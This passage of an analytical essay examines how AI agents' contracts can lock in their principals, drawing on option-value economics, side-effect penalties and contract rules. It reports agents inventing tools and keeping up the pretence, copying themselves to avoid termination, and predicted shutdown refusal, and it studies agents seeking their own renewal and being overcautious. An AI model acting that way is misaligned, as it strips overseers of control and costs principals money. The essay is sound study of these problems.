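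Some of Mona's commitments were mistakes. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Nextgov reports that Mona also booked an event for 150 people and forgot to tell the staff. An agent can bind its principal through incompetence alone, so a long list of commitments is weak evidence of the agent's motives.

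The agents in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) ran seven vending machines in the offices of AI and technology companies. They tried to reach new markets and win more customers, but Andon Labs saw no more power-seeking than a growing business would call for, and no agent refused maintenance or shutdown. An employee caught one agent, which ran on GPT-5, inventing a purchasing tool and warned it that the company might replace its model or shut it down. The agent kept up the pretence but offered to stop using the tool, then moved on to the next order with no visible attempt to make itself harder to replace.

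Andon Labs' vending machine experiment is some evidence against the idea that agents generally try to secure their own renewal. But Andon Labs didn't compare agents that expected to lose their jobs with agents that didn't, and the models are now more than a year old. Running a vending machine also gives an agent few chances to sign long contracts.

The same report shows agents making reckless promises to please customers. One, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After questions about the finances, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders from that promotion. Andon Labs blames training that prepares models to be helpful chatbots rather than to run businesses. An agent like this could sign a bad contract just because the supplier seemed keen.

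Agents have behaved differently when their task was closer to staying in operation. *OpenLife* (2026) describes long-running agents with shrinking budgets. They changed strategy instead of stopping, partly by shifting from broadcasting to building relationships. Relationships can make an agent harder to replace, but they are also a sensible way to earn money, and the evidence is only a handful of case studies. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), an agent responsible for keeping a service running created a backup copy when threatened with termination.

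None of these studies measures whether agents commit their principals to more when renewal is in doubt. Andon Market couldn't have been a test of this, because its backers had agreed to cover three years of costs without pressing for a profit, an employee told Axios.

### A test

An experiment could use the one-year contract described above. Researchers would have the same model run a simulated café many times, with a check-in after three months. In each run, the model would choose between paying $1,000 a month and signing for a year at a fixed price, set between 40 percent below and 10 percent above the monthly price. The monthly price would never change, so the longer contract would not protect against price rises. The researchers would tell the model either that renewal was certain or that the principal had a 20 or 40 percent chance of not renewing.

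The table gives the smallest discount at which the agent should sign for a year, depending on its reason for committing. A discount below zero means the agent would pay extra for the longer contract.

| Reason for committing | Renewal certain | 20 percent chance of stopping | 40 percent chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| It benefits the principal overall | Just above 0 | 15 percent | 30 percent |
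| It lowers the monthly bill | Just above 0 | Just above 0 | Just above 0 |
| It makes renewal more likely | Just above 0 | Below 0 | Below 0 |

An agent with mixed motives might sign the longer contract at a 5 percent discount, and that choice would be hard to interpret. The researchers could therefore vary who decides on renewal. In half the runs, a manager would decide after weighing the cost of leaving, and in the other half, a lottery with the same stated odds would decide. An agent seeking renewal would have a reason to pay extra for the longer contract only when the manager decides, since no contract can influence the lottery. An agent concerned with the principal's costs or the monthly bill should never pay extra.

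The researchers could also tell some agents that any payments still owed after stopping would count against their results. An agent that had overlooked this cost should start asking for discounts of about 15 and 30 percent, while one that already counted it should behave as before. The researchers would make some simulated suppliers pushy and others indifferent to detect agents that sign to please people. Asking the agents simple questions about the contract beforehand would help identify those that had misunderstood it.

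A simulation may not predict behaviour in a real business, especially if the model recognizes it as a test. A company with several hundred working agents could run a simpler version. It would randomly schedule each agent's next check-in for one month or six months ahead, tell the agent the date, and compare the contracts the two groups sign in the first two weeks. An agent acting for its principal should be more reluctant to sign a one-year contract when the principal might stop after a month, because more of the payments would be wasted. If agents with early check-ins signed longer contracts, especially ones with penalties for replacing the agent, the company would have good reason to suspect they were trying to secure their own renewal.

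## Measuring the options an action closes

An agent has to weigh a saving now against a choice its principal may want later. This is fairly easy for a service contract with a known price and one stopping date. It is harder when the agent doesn't know what the principal might want to do instead, or when the action has no price, such as choosing a format for the company's records. Economists have put a value on the chance to decide later, and AI researchers have measured how much an action leaves possible.

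### The value of waiting

Economists developed the idea for land. A government that leaves a forest standing can still clear it later, but it can't put back a forest it has cleared. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) showed that the usual comparison of average costs and benefits undervalues preservation in such cases, even if the government doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

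Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. A landowner who waits will learn, before the second period, how much preserving the land (P) and developing it (D) would then be worth. The *option value* of waiting is

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]),

where E is the average over everything the owner might learn. An owner who chooses after learning gets the better of P and D every time. One who has to fix the later use today gets only the larger of the two averages. The difference is never negative, because an owner can always ignore what they learn.

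OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest. Waiting and then preserving it is worth 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while waiting and then converting it to farmland is worth 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, an owner who had to choose today would preserve the forest and get 190 on average. An owner who can choose after learning the forest's value gets 320 or 140, which averages 230, so being able to choose later is worth 40.

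The option is worth nothing if the owner won't learn anything in the meantime, or if the same choice is best whatever the owner learns. A principal therefore has little reason to pay to keep its exit cheap at a check-in that will reveal nothing new. Waiting can also close options. An agent that puts off signing a lease may lose the shop. Delaying cuts in greenhouse gas emissions avoids spending that nobody can recover, but it allows warming that may be just as irreversible.

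The original results cover all-or-nothing choices. For decisions about how much to invest, economists have found cases where the prospect of learning more makes it sensible to commit more at the start. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that these exceptions are rarer than earlier papers implied and probably unimportant in practice.

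There is little evidence on how much lost options matter, and it is mixed. The OECD describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation right. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more came to over 75 percent of what people would pay on average. An agent shouldn't assume that lost options are the largest item in the calculation, since a better estimate of the expected benefit may matter more.

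### A lease with a break fee

Suppose an agent is renting premises for a shop. It can sign a 36-month lease at $4,000 a month, with a $24,000 fee for leaving early, or rent month to month at $5,000. The principal will review the shop once, after six months, and either close it or keep it open for the full three years. The table shows the total rent and fees.

| | Close at month 6 | Stay 36 months |
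|---|---|---|
| 36-month lease | $48,000 | $144,000 |
| Month to month | $30,000 | $180,000 |

The lease costs $18,000 more if the principal closes the shop and $36,000 less if it stays. It is therefore cheaper on average unless the chance of closing is above two thirds. (If the principal could close the shop on any date, the lease would be the more expensive choice for every closure before month 24.)

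Signing the lease also changes the decision at month 6. Counting rent alone, the threshold for renewing with monthly rent is $150,000, because 30 payments of $5,000 remain and leaving is free. With the lease, the threshold is $96,000, which is 30 payments of $4,000 minus the $24,000 fee for leaving. Cheaper rent accounts for $30,000 of the $54,000 difference, and the fee accounts for the rest.

The chance of closing depends on the lease, but the two-thirds rule treats it as fixed. If the benefit from month 6 onwards turns out to be $110,000, a principal with monthly rent should close the shop and one with the lease should keep it open. The lease then leaves the principal only $4,000 worse off overall, because staying open is cheaper than paying the fee.

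More generally, the principal gets the greater of B − R and F − X at the check-in. If a commitment lowers F − X by some amount, the principal's average loss is at most that amount times the chance the principal would have stopped without the commitment. The loss is at least that amount times the chance the principal will still stop with it.

Suppose the benefit after month 6 is equally likely to be anything from zero to $300,000. At a rent of $4,000, the principal would close the shop 40 percent of the time if leaving were free and 32 percent of the time with the fee. By restricting this choice, the fee costs the principal $8,640 on average. The lower rent is worth $22,500 on average, so the agent should sign.

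### Counting what remains possible

The lease states what leaving costs, but many actions come with no such figure, and nobody can list everything a principal might later want. AI researchers have looked for ways to protect future choices without such a list. They worked with agents that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and reduced the reward when an agent closed options.

One simple method penalizes the agent when it can no longer return to where it started. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, pointed out that this ignores the size of the damage. The penalty reaches its maximum after the agent breaks one vase, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid breaking ninety-nine more. Similarly, an agent that had signed a lease it couldn't cancel would face no further penalty for signing a second.

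Their alternative, *relative reachability*, looks at every situation the agent might want to reach. The reachability of situation y from situation x is

reach(x, y) = the highest average of γ^N that the agent can achieve,

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ is 1 or slightly less. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty compares the current situation, s, with a baseline, s′, such as the situation that would exist if the agent had done nothing:

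penalty = average over all y of max{reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0}.

With γ set to 1, an action that puts 5 of 100 situations permanently out of reach has a penalty of 0.05, and one that puts 50 out of reach has a penalty of 0.5. In one test, an agent had to move a box out of its way. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner for good, while a slightly longer one left it movable. The agent couldn't restore the exact starting position after either route, so the simple penalty made no difference. It took the short route with that penalty and the longer one with relative reachability.

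Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced situations with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra goals and discourages any action that changes how well it could pursue them. If Q_i(a) is how well the agent could do at goal i after action a, its adjusted reward is

r(a) − λ × [sum of |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)|] ÷ [sum of Q_i(nothing)],

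where r(a) is the ordinary reward, "nothing" means doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra goals can be random. An action that interferes with many goals, such as breaking a machine, probably also interferes with whatever the designer really wanted.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, undoing its own good work and blocking a delivery. Attainable utility preservation passed all five tests, and in further experiments as few as five random goals were enough. Relative reachability failed the tests involving the off switch and the undone work, though Turner and colleagues expected it to pass if it used some of their design choices. A version of their method that couldn't simulate the future also disabled the off switch.

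In *future tasks*, the agent gets a bonus for remaining able to do other jobs in the same place. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reasoned that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. In the simplest case, the bonus is

β × sum of w_i × γ^(N_i),

where w_i is the probability that task i comes next, N_i is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it, and β is the importance of later tasks. A second version also works out how many steps the task would have taken if the agent had done nothing so far, and uses the larger number. The agent then gains nothing by making later tasks easier than they would have been anyway.

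The table shows the average number of unwanted actions per attempt. In the sushi test, the agent could walk straight to its goal or take a dish that a diner was about to eat.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vases broken | Boxes stuck, simple test | Boxes stuck, two-coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
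| Future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are exact calculations for tiny worlds. On a puzzle with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and an approximation left about one box stuck per attempt. A company has too many possible situations to list, so these experiments are useful mainly for the incentives they reveal.

### Compared with what?

Several of those incentives come from the choice of baseline. The agent took the sushi because an eaten dish counts as a lost option no matter who eats it. If a purchasing agent were penalized for every option that disappeared, it would have a reason to stop the company's human buyers from resigning, even if they had found better jobs.

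Comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted avoids that problem but can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In the 2018 tests, one agent had to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Under most versions of this baseline, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. An agent that rescued a struggling supplier might likewise have a reason to let the supplier fail afterwards.

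The agent can instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, as attainable utility preservation does. It then has no reason to put the vase back, but it can overlook delayed harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to open a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The method penalizes opening the door, whether or not the agent closes it afterward. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

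A free software trial that turns into a paid subscription poses the same problem, because once the trial has begun, the subscription will be charged unless someone cancels. Before taking an action, the agent could compare what ending its mandate at the next check-in would be worth with and without that action. It would have to repeat the comparison before each cancellation deadline, because letting the deadline pass is also an action.

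### When the agent can't be replaced

All three methods measure the options still open to the *agent*. A principal deciding whether to renew the agent's mandate needs to know what options it would have without the agent, and one set can grow while the other shrinks.

Suppose a company may later want to pursue any of three projects. The table shows what each project would be worth, in thousands of dollars, under the present agent and under a successor. The agent can keep its records in a private format that only it reads well, or sell a spare van.

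| | With this agent | With a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither action | 50 | 45 |
| Private records | 52 | 25 |
| Van sold | 45 | 40 |

Attainable utility preservation measures a change of 2 per project for the private records and 5 for selling the van, so it discourages the sale more. But the private records reduce the company's fallback by 20, while selling the van reduces it by only 5. Relative reachability and the future-tasks bonus would not discourage the private records at all, since the agent can still do everything it could do before.

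Attainable utility preservation does better with a contract designed to secure renewal. It penalizes gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses, which Turner and colleagues chose partly because an agent that escapes shutdown can do much more than one that doesn't. An agent that expected to be dismissed would receive a large penalty for signing a contract that prevented its dismissal. If the agent expected renewal anyway, the same contract would hardly change what it could do, so the penalty would be small even if leaving the contract would cost the principal $50,000.

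The measure a principal needs is the change in F − X. A simple charge for an action is

the chance of stopping × (F − X without the action, minus F − X with it).

If the chance of stopping is 30 percent, the principal's expected loss is 6 from the private records and 1.5 from selling the van, before counting the money from the sale. When the principal's later goals are uncertain, the agent can average F over them, as the future-tasks method averages over jobs. The charge can also be negative when an action raises F, as writing clear handover notes does, so an agent that used this charge would have a reason to write them.

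This charge misses some kinds of dependence. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, overinvestment raised the fallback, so the principal still has to check whether an investment was worth its price.

### Empowering the human

Some researchers have tried to measure people's options directly through *empowerment*, the influence that someone's actions have on what happens next. Its standard measure is the greatest possible *mutual information* between a series of actions and the resulting situation, which is how much one can learn about the result from knowing the actions. Someone with four choices has two bits of empowerment if each choice reliably leads to a different result, and none if they all lead to the same one.

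Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied this to an assistant that suggests computer code. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence while typing routine code that anyone could predict. The assistant should write that part and stop when a real choice comes up. A language model estimated the probability of the code people had actually written, and the training examples used the longest stretch for which

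−log(probability of the whole stretch) < η,

where η is a limit chosen beforehand. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31 percent more often.

An agent could do business in a similar way, finding premises and comparing terms but leaving the signature to its principal. However, the study is small, and its rule for when to stop would not transfer well to contracts. The assistant stops at text that is hard to predict, but some of the most binding clauses are standard. It would fill in an automatic renewal clause, for example, because the wording is routine.

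*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) goes further and proposes human power as the agent's main objective. It defines power as the ability to pursue many different goals, and its measure gives more weight to people who have little power. The agent would favour actions that score well but would not always choose the highest-scoring one.

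This counts the right people's options, but those options can still depend on the agent. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) predicts that an agent with such an objective would sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused, but only when refusing increased total human power. The paper leaves open whether this is undesirable, but it clearly can be for a principal. A company with an excellent agent and no human buyers may be able to do a great deal, but only while the agent keeps running. The more the company relies on the agent, the more power it loses when the agent stops, and the stronger the agent's reason to refuse to be stopped.

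Empowerment may be more useful for watching agents than for directing them. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated how much influence agents had over websites and other software. In one experiment, an agent running on GPT-4o had to find login details before it could manage an online shop. It succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts, and its estimated empowerment rose sharply when it typed the correct username and password. A monitor could use such jumps to alert the principal when an agent gains access to something new.

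The measure also gave some false signals. One model scored highly because it went to websites outside the test in 40 percent of its attempts. In a customer-service test, small models scored highly because they invented tools that didn't exist and produced many different error messages. Song and colleagues also note that having more options isn't always better, since one good job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. A measure that only counts options would also miss the effect of a break fee, which leaves every option open but makes some of them more expensive.

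### Forecasts and other people's options

Even the simple charge for an action requires an estimate of how likely the principal is to stop, and the agent is a poor source for that estimate. An agent confident in its work will probably expect renewal and treat long contracts as nearly free. In the lease example, with a fixed chance of closing, signing saves $3,600 on average if that chance is 60 percent and costs $1,800 if it is 70 percent. Few people could tell in advance whether the chance was 60 or 70 percent. The agent doesn't need great precision, because a wrong choice near the break-even point costs little, but it can lose a lot of money by treating a likely stop as nearly impossible.

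The agent also has to notice that an action closes an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests this with cases in which merely reading something prevents a change the agent will later need to make. It notes that other recent tests of side effects focus on actions that obviously change something. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) says that researchers have mostly dealt with the side effects of language-model agents by testing for them, and tries training instead. None of its trained agents learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant. Such agents may also fail to ask whether their principal wants a commitment such as a three-year lease.

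Whose options should count is partly a moral question. Relative reachability gives every situation equal weight, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning better weights from people, because some options matter far more than others. A principal that will never open a second shop loses nothing when an agent closes off that possibility. But keeping a principal's options open can limit someone else's. A shop assistant with a two-year contract can rent a flat more easily than one whose employer can end the job tomorrow. An agent that considers only F − X will treat the assistant's security purely as a cost, so the principal should decide what it owes its staff and suppliers before asking the agent to keep exits cheap.

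### An agent too cautious to be useful

Finishing a job also closes options. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the attempt, so the agent could no longer pursue any of its extra goals. This brought a penalty of λ, leaving a total reward of 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. An instruction to limit side effects, like the one in OpenAI's rules for its models, leaves the model to judge how much weight side effects deserve.

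*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by using scores from other models, and found that stricter limits on unwanted behaviour generally left more software problems unsolved. *SafeAgent* (2025) notes that an agent that declares every job finished at once is perfectly safe but useless. Its safety method raised the share of tasks that four open-weight models completed from 30–88 percent to 72–100 percent. An agent that starts out careless can evidently become both more cautious and more useful. But those tests concerned risky uses of tools, and an agent usually gives up much less by avoiding a dangerous command than by turning down a good contract.

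If the chance of closing the shop at month 6 is 20 percent, renting month to month costs the principal $25,200 more on average than signing the long lease. An overly cautious agent that refused every such lease because the principal might want to leave would cost the principal that much on average each time. The principal would probably not notice, since the missed discount wouldn't appear on any bill.

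## Rules and contract terms that keep stopping affordable

Before the work starts, a principal can decide which commitments the agent may make, how long they may last and what ending them may cost, rather than leave all of this to the agent's judgment. Governments have limited their own officials in this way for decades, and the European Union now requires something similar of banks. Developers and researchers have also proposed rules for AI agents, but most limit what the agent does, not what its principal will owe afterwards.

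### Governments facing an election

When Australia's House of Representatives dissolves before an election, ministers stay in office even though voters may replace them within weeks. Until the result is clear, the government follows *caretaker conventions*, which are customs about what it should put off. They aim to ensure that the government's actions "do not bind an incoming government and limit its freedom of action", according to guidance from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Ordinary administration continues, but ministers avoid significant appointments, major contracts or undertakings, and major policy decisions that are likely to commit the next government.

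To decide whether a contract is major, officials should consider its price, whether it is routine, and whether it would entrench a policy the parties disagree about. If a contract can't wait, the minister can consult the opposition, or officials can add a clause that lets the next government end it. If a post can't stay empty, the minister can make an acting or short-term appointment.

In the renewal rule, the conventions keep X from rising just before a decision. The rule on appointments also protects F, because a new government can choose its own people instead of paying to remove its predecessor's. The conventions do not affect R or contracts already in force.

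Caretaker conventions are not law, and they begin late. In September 2014 the government of Victoria, an Australian state with such conventions, signed a contract for the East West Link, a road tunnel in Melbourne. The caretaker period was still five weeks away, so the conventions didn't apply. The opposition had already said it would not honour the contract, and the government promised the builders compensation if a court struck it down. The opposition won in November and abandoned the road. Victoria paid the builders A$339 million to settle, and its auditor-general put the total cost of the project at more than A$1.1 billion, some of which the state could recover by selling property.

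In New Zealand in 1984, Robert Muldoon had just lost an election but was still prime minister. Investors were selling the currency because they expected a devaluation, and the incoming government asked Muldoon to devalue at once. He refused for several days before giving in. New Zealand's convention now requires an outgoing government to follow its successor's advice on urgent matters, even if it disagrees.

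A principal could allow the agent only routine commitments in the two weeks before a check-in. But the agent could still sign a long lease three weeks before the check-in, so the principal also needs a limit that covers the whole mandate. The two-week rule also needs an exception for emergencies. If a shop's freezer breaks in the last week, the agent should ask the principal what to do instead of waiting for the check-in.

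### Contracts that the US government can end

Most US federal contracts contain a *termination for convenience* clause. It lets the government end all or part of the contract whenever it decides this is in its interest, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong.

Under the standard clause for fixed-price contracts, the contractor recovers the price of finished work, its costs on unfinished work, a reasonable profit on the work it has done, the cost of settling with its subcontractors and the expense of preparing its claim. It can't recover the profit it would have earned on the rest of the contract, or wider losses such as business it turned away. If it would have lost money on the whole contract, it gets no profit and only part of its costs.

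Suppose a contractor agrees to do a job for 110, expects it to cost 100 and has spent 40 when the government ends the contract. Under ordinary contract law it could claim 50, which is the price minus the 60 it no longer has to spend. Under the clause it gets about 44, its costs plus 10 percent.

That reduces X by only 6, but the clause matters much more when the supplier's costs are low. A software company that has sold a three-year subscription for $99,000 may spend almost nothing serving that customer. If the customer leaves after a year, most of the remaining $66,000 is profit the company hasn't yet earned, and a clause like the government's would remove that profit from X.

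The federal government can cancel a contract even when its officials leave out a required termination clause. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the army had cancelled a housing project, and the builder pointed out that the contract had no such clause. The court read one into the contract because regulations required it. A private company can't count on a court to do this, so it should put the clause in the standard terms its agent uses. Suppliers may charge more for it or refuse it. Federal contractors accept it partly because the government is a large customer.

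Another law, the Antideficiency Act, limits what federal officials can promise. Unless a statute says otherwise, they may not commit more money than Congress has appropriated or sign contracts before it has appropriated any. This caps both R and X, since the limit covers promises to pay for finishing the work and for leaving it. Officials who break the law can lose their jobs. Deliberate violations are a crime, though apparently nobody has ever been convicted of one.

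The Act also covers promises with no stated price. Many online services require customers to cover any losses the provider suffers because of their use. In 2012 the Justice Department concluded that federal employees who accepted such terms could violate the Act, because the potential bill had no limit. A rule adopted the next year made these clauses unenforceable against the government, but private principals have no such protection. An AI agent that signs up for several online services a week may accept many such clauses.

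When an agency signs a contract for several years, it can set a *cancellation ceiling*, the most that the contractor can receive if the agency cancels the later years. Suppose a contractor spends $10 million on tools to build trucks, which it will deliver in equal yearly batches over five years. The ceiling would fall by $2 million with each batch, from $8 million after the first year to $2 million after the fourth. The agency therefore knows from the start how much cancelling could cost.

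But an internal limit may not bind outsiders. In *Salazar v. Ramah Navajo Chapter* (2012), Congress had provided enough money to pay any one of a group of tribal contractors in full, but not all of them. The Supreme Court held that the government still owed each contractor the full amount, because no contractor could keep track of the government's debts to the others. Similarly, a supplier can't see how much an AI agent has already promised to other suppliers.

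### Exit plans and switching rights in the European Union

The European rules mainly address F. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025. Under article 28, a bank that relies on an outside technology service for a critical or important function needs an exit strategy that lets it leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving its customers worse service. It must identify alternatives, write a plan for moving the service and its data to another provider or back in-house, test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also keep a register of its contracts for technology services. Article 30 requires the contract to include a transition period during which the old provider keeps the service running.

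Under article 28, a bank that used another company's AI agent to approve loans would probably have to plan for losing it. Writing the plan can reveal early that nobody at the bank knows how to do the work. But article 28 doesn't make leaving affordable, and even an excellent plan can describe a move that would take a year and cost 50 million euros. A test of the plan can be anything from a discussion to a weekend of approving loans without the provider, and only the weekend would show whether the staff can cope.

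The EU's Data Act deals more directly with the cost of switching. Since September 2025 it has given customers of cloud services, including software they use over the internet, a right to leave with no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to help with the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It may charge only what the switch costs it, and from January 12, 2027, it may charge nothing. (The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to relax the rules for some older contracts.)

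The customer can take the data it supplied and the data its use of the service generated. If the agent runs as a cloud service, this seems to include the agent's notes on suppliers and customers, but not the vendor's model. A successor could then start with the notes, which raises F. The Act does less about X, because a fixed-term contract can still include a penalty for leaving early if the provider discloses it beforehand. It also doesn't apply to landlords, staff or bakeries.

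### Timers, cost limits and backup agents

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, applies similar ideas to agents. An agent and its user should first agree on a scope that covers the goals the agent may pursue, the time and money it may spend, and when it must ask. The software could store this scope as a record with fields such as "latest_time" and "max_cost". Every scope must include a "shutdown timer", after which the agent stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. Anyone the agent delegates work to, including other agents and outside parties, must follow the same scope and respect requests to stop.

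Within its scope, the agent was to prefer actions that are easy to reverse, especially those it could reverse itself without giving the user more work. Before an irreversible step, it was to prepare for a sudden shutdown, for example by making backups, testing the step safely, and writing down what it had done and how to undo it. These notes protect F because a successor can use them.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated October 29, 2026, announced that the document has since been revised to group its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. In a change that matters for commitments, the principle of controlling side effects moved from the level of rules that no user can override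 to a level that users can override explicitly. A principal who tells an agent to do whatever it takes could switch off some of this caution without meaning to. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Under the new version, models should also support oversight, correction and shutdown, and should not get around restrictions by delegating.

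Written rules don't guarantee how an agent will behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's released models don't yet fully follow the spec. It also says a model should weigh the preference for reversible actions against other aims, such as finishing the task quickly. An agent under pressure to open a shop by Friday might reasonably choose the one-year lease.

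OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "dots", always-on agents that take on continuing responsibilities. The user sets custom rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. A limit on commitments seems better placed in a check outside the agent than in the agent's own judgment, provided the check accounts for what an action will cost later.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, ties an agent's authority to how far others can undo its work. It calls for tighter control over sending an email outside the company, making a financial trade or deleting a database than over drafting an email, which is easy to undo. Agents with a poor or short record would face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of each transaction. If a reversible task goes wrong, the system can automatically pass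 it to another agent, but it should stop or call a human if the task is critical and irreversible.

Tomašev and colleagues also want contracts between agents to state what the worker receives if the customer cancels. This protects the worker and lets the customer know X in advance. A contract can also name a backup agent that takes over the task and the payment if the first agent fails to prove its progress by a deadline. That protects F, but only when the first agent fails. A principal that changes its mind would need a clause it can trigger itself.

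In their framework, reversibility is a matter of degree but has no unit. A tenant can usually pay to get out of a lease, and the price depends on how many months are left, so a dollar amount is more useful here than a label. Nobody has yet tried out the framework as a whole.

Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes a routine for teams that share work with AI. A named person answers for everything the AI produces. The team keeps a register of what it has delegated and can return any task to a human "without friction or stigma". The team gives an AI system more independence in steps, with a recommended minimum of three, five and then eight work cycles before each one, but any team member can reduce that independence immediately. The team also regularly does some delegated work without AI to keep its skills. In an invented scenario, a developer admits they haven't written a certain kind of test from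 scratch for three months, and the team schedules a round of human-only testing.

These rules mainly protect F, and Bara hasn't yet tested them in the field and expects some teams to ignore them under pressure. The register lists the tasks a team has given to the AI, so a company would have to extend it to cover what the AI has promised to other people.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal, the code ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

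### A lease outlasts the timer

A budget and a deadline can be enough for a short task. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for making the bookings. The flight and hotel bookings remain in place after the agent's authority ends, as the user wants. If the meetings are cancelled, the user can lose at most $4,000, because the agent has paid for everything within its budget.

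A lease is different because most of the cost comes later. An agent with a budget of $10,000 could sign a three-year lease at $3,000 a month, pay the first month's rent and still have $7,000 left. If the cost limit counts only payments, the agent has obeyed it while committing its principal to another $105,000. The principal must keep paying rent after the timer runs out and the agent stops.

Stop-work requests have the same weakness. A builder can stop work within the hour and still bill for the cancelled job, and a landlord has no work to stop. To keep stopping affordable, these rules would have to limit what the principal will owe at the check-in.

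### Setting a ceiling on the exit cost

The renewal rule can supply that limit. Let B* be the highest expected benefit at which the principal still wants to be free to stop. The renewal threshold, R − X + F, must then be at least B*, which means that

X ≤ R + F − B*.

If B* equals R + F, the ceiling is zero, and the principal can stop as soon as the project is no longer worth renewing on its merits. A lower B* allows some exit cost, and therefore some cheaper, longer contracts, but the principal will sometimes continue a project that is slightly worse than its alternative.

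Commitments should end soon after the check-in, but not on the same day. If the check-in is on March 31 and every contract ends that day, the agent has no premises on April 1 even if the principal renews the mandate. If the contracts end in mid-April instead, a principal who stops pays for two more weeks, but there is time to extend the contracts or close down properly. The last day for giving notice should also fall after the check-in. If it doesn't, the principal should hold the check-in earlier.

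Longer commitments need the principal's approval. When requesting it, the agent should state what the company would owe if it stopped at each of the next few check-ins and what the shortest available contract would cost. An approved contract still counts towards the ceiling unless the principal raises it. Approvals also have to be rare. OpenAI warned that asking users to confirm trivial steps could teach them to confirm everything, and a manager who approves 30 contracts a week is unlikely to read them.

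The agent should keep a running list of its obligations, much like the register that DORA requires banks to keep. Each entry gives the other party, the end date, the last day for giving notice, the amount owed if the principal stops at the next check-in, and whether another manager could take over the contract. Someone else should check the list against the bank statements and the agent's email, because the agent may leave things out by mistake.

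Before the check-in, a person or another agent should rehearse the handover by doing the work for a day or two with only the list and the agent's notes. The company should hold all the accounts in its own name so that a successor can use them.

An instruction to the agent is a weak way to enforce the ceiling. A better way would be to have a separate program control the company's signature and payment card, add up the commitments and refuse any that would exceed the ceiling. An ordinary email can also bind the company, so the company should limit the agent's apparent authority by telling suppliers in writing what the agent may agree to.

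### A repair workshop

Suppose a chain of kitchen shops has an agent run a repair workshop from January to December. The agent's mandate lasts three months at a time, and the first check-in is on March 31. The agent can rent a workshop, lease a van and subscribe to booking software, either for the whole year or on terms that allow cancellation at short notice. It also hires two technicians. The company has decided to give them a month's notice whatever happens, so their cost is the same either way.

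| | Whole year: monthly price | Whole year: owed if stopped on March 31 | Short notice: monthly price | Short notice: owed if stopped on March 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | $3,000 | $27,000 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Van | $700 | $6,300 | $900 | $0 |
| Booking software | $400 | $3,600 | $500 | $0 |
| Two technicians | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Total | $13,100 | $45,900 | $13,900 | $12,500 |

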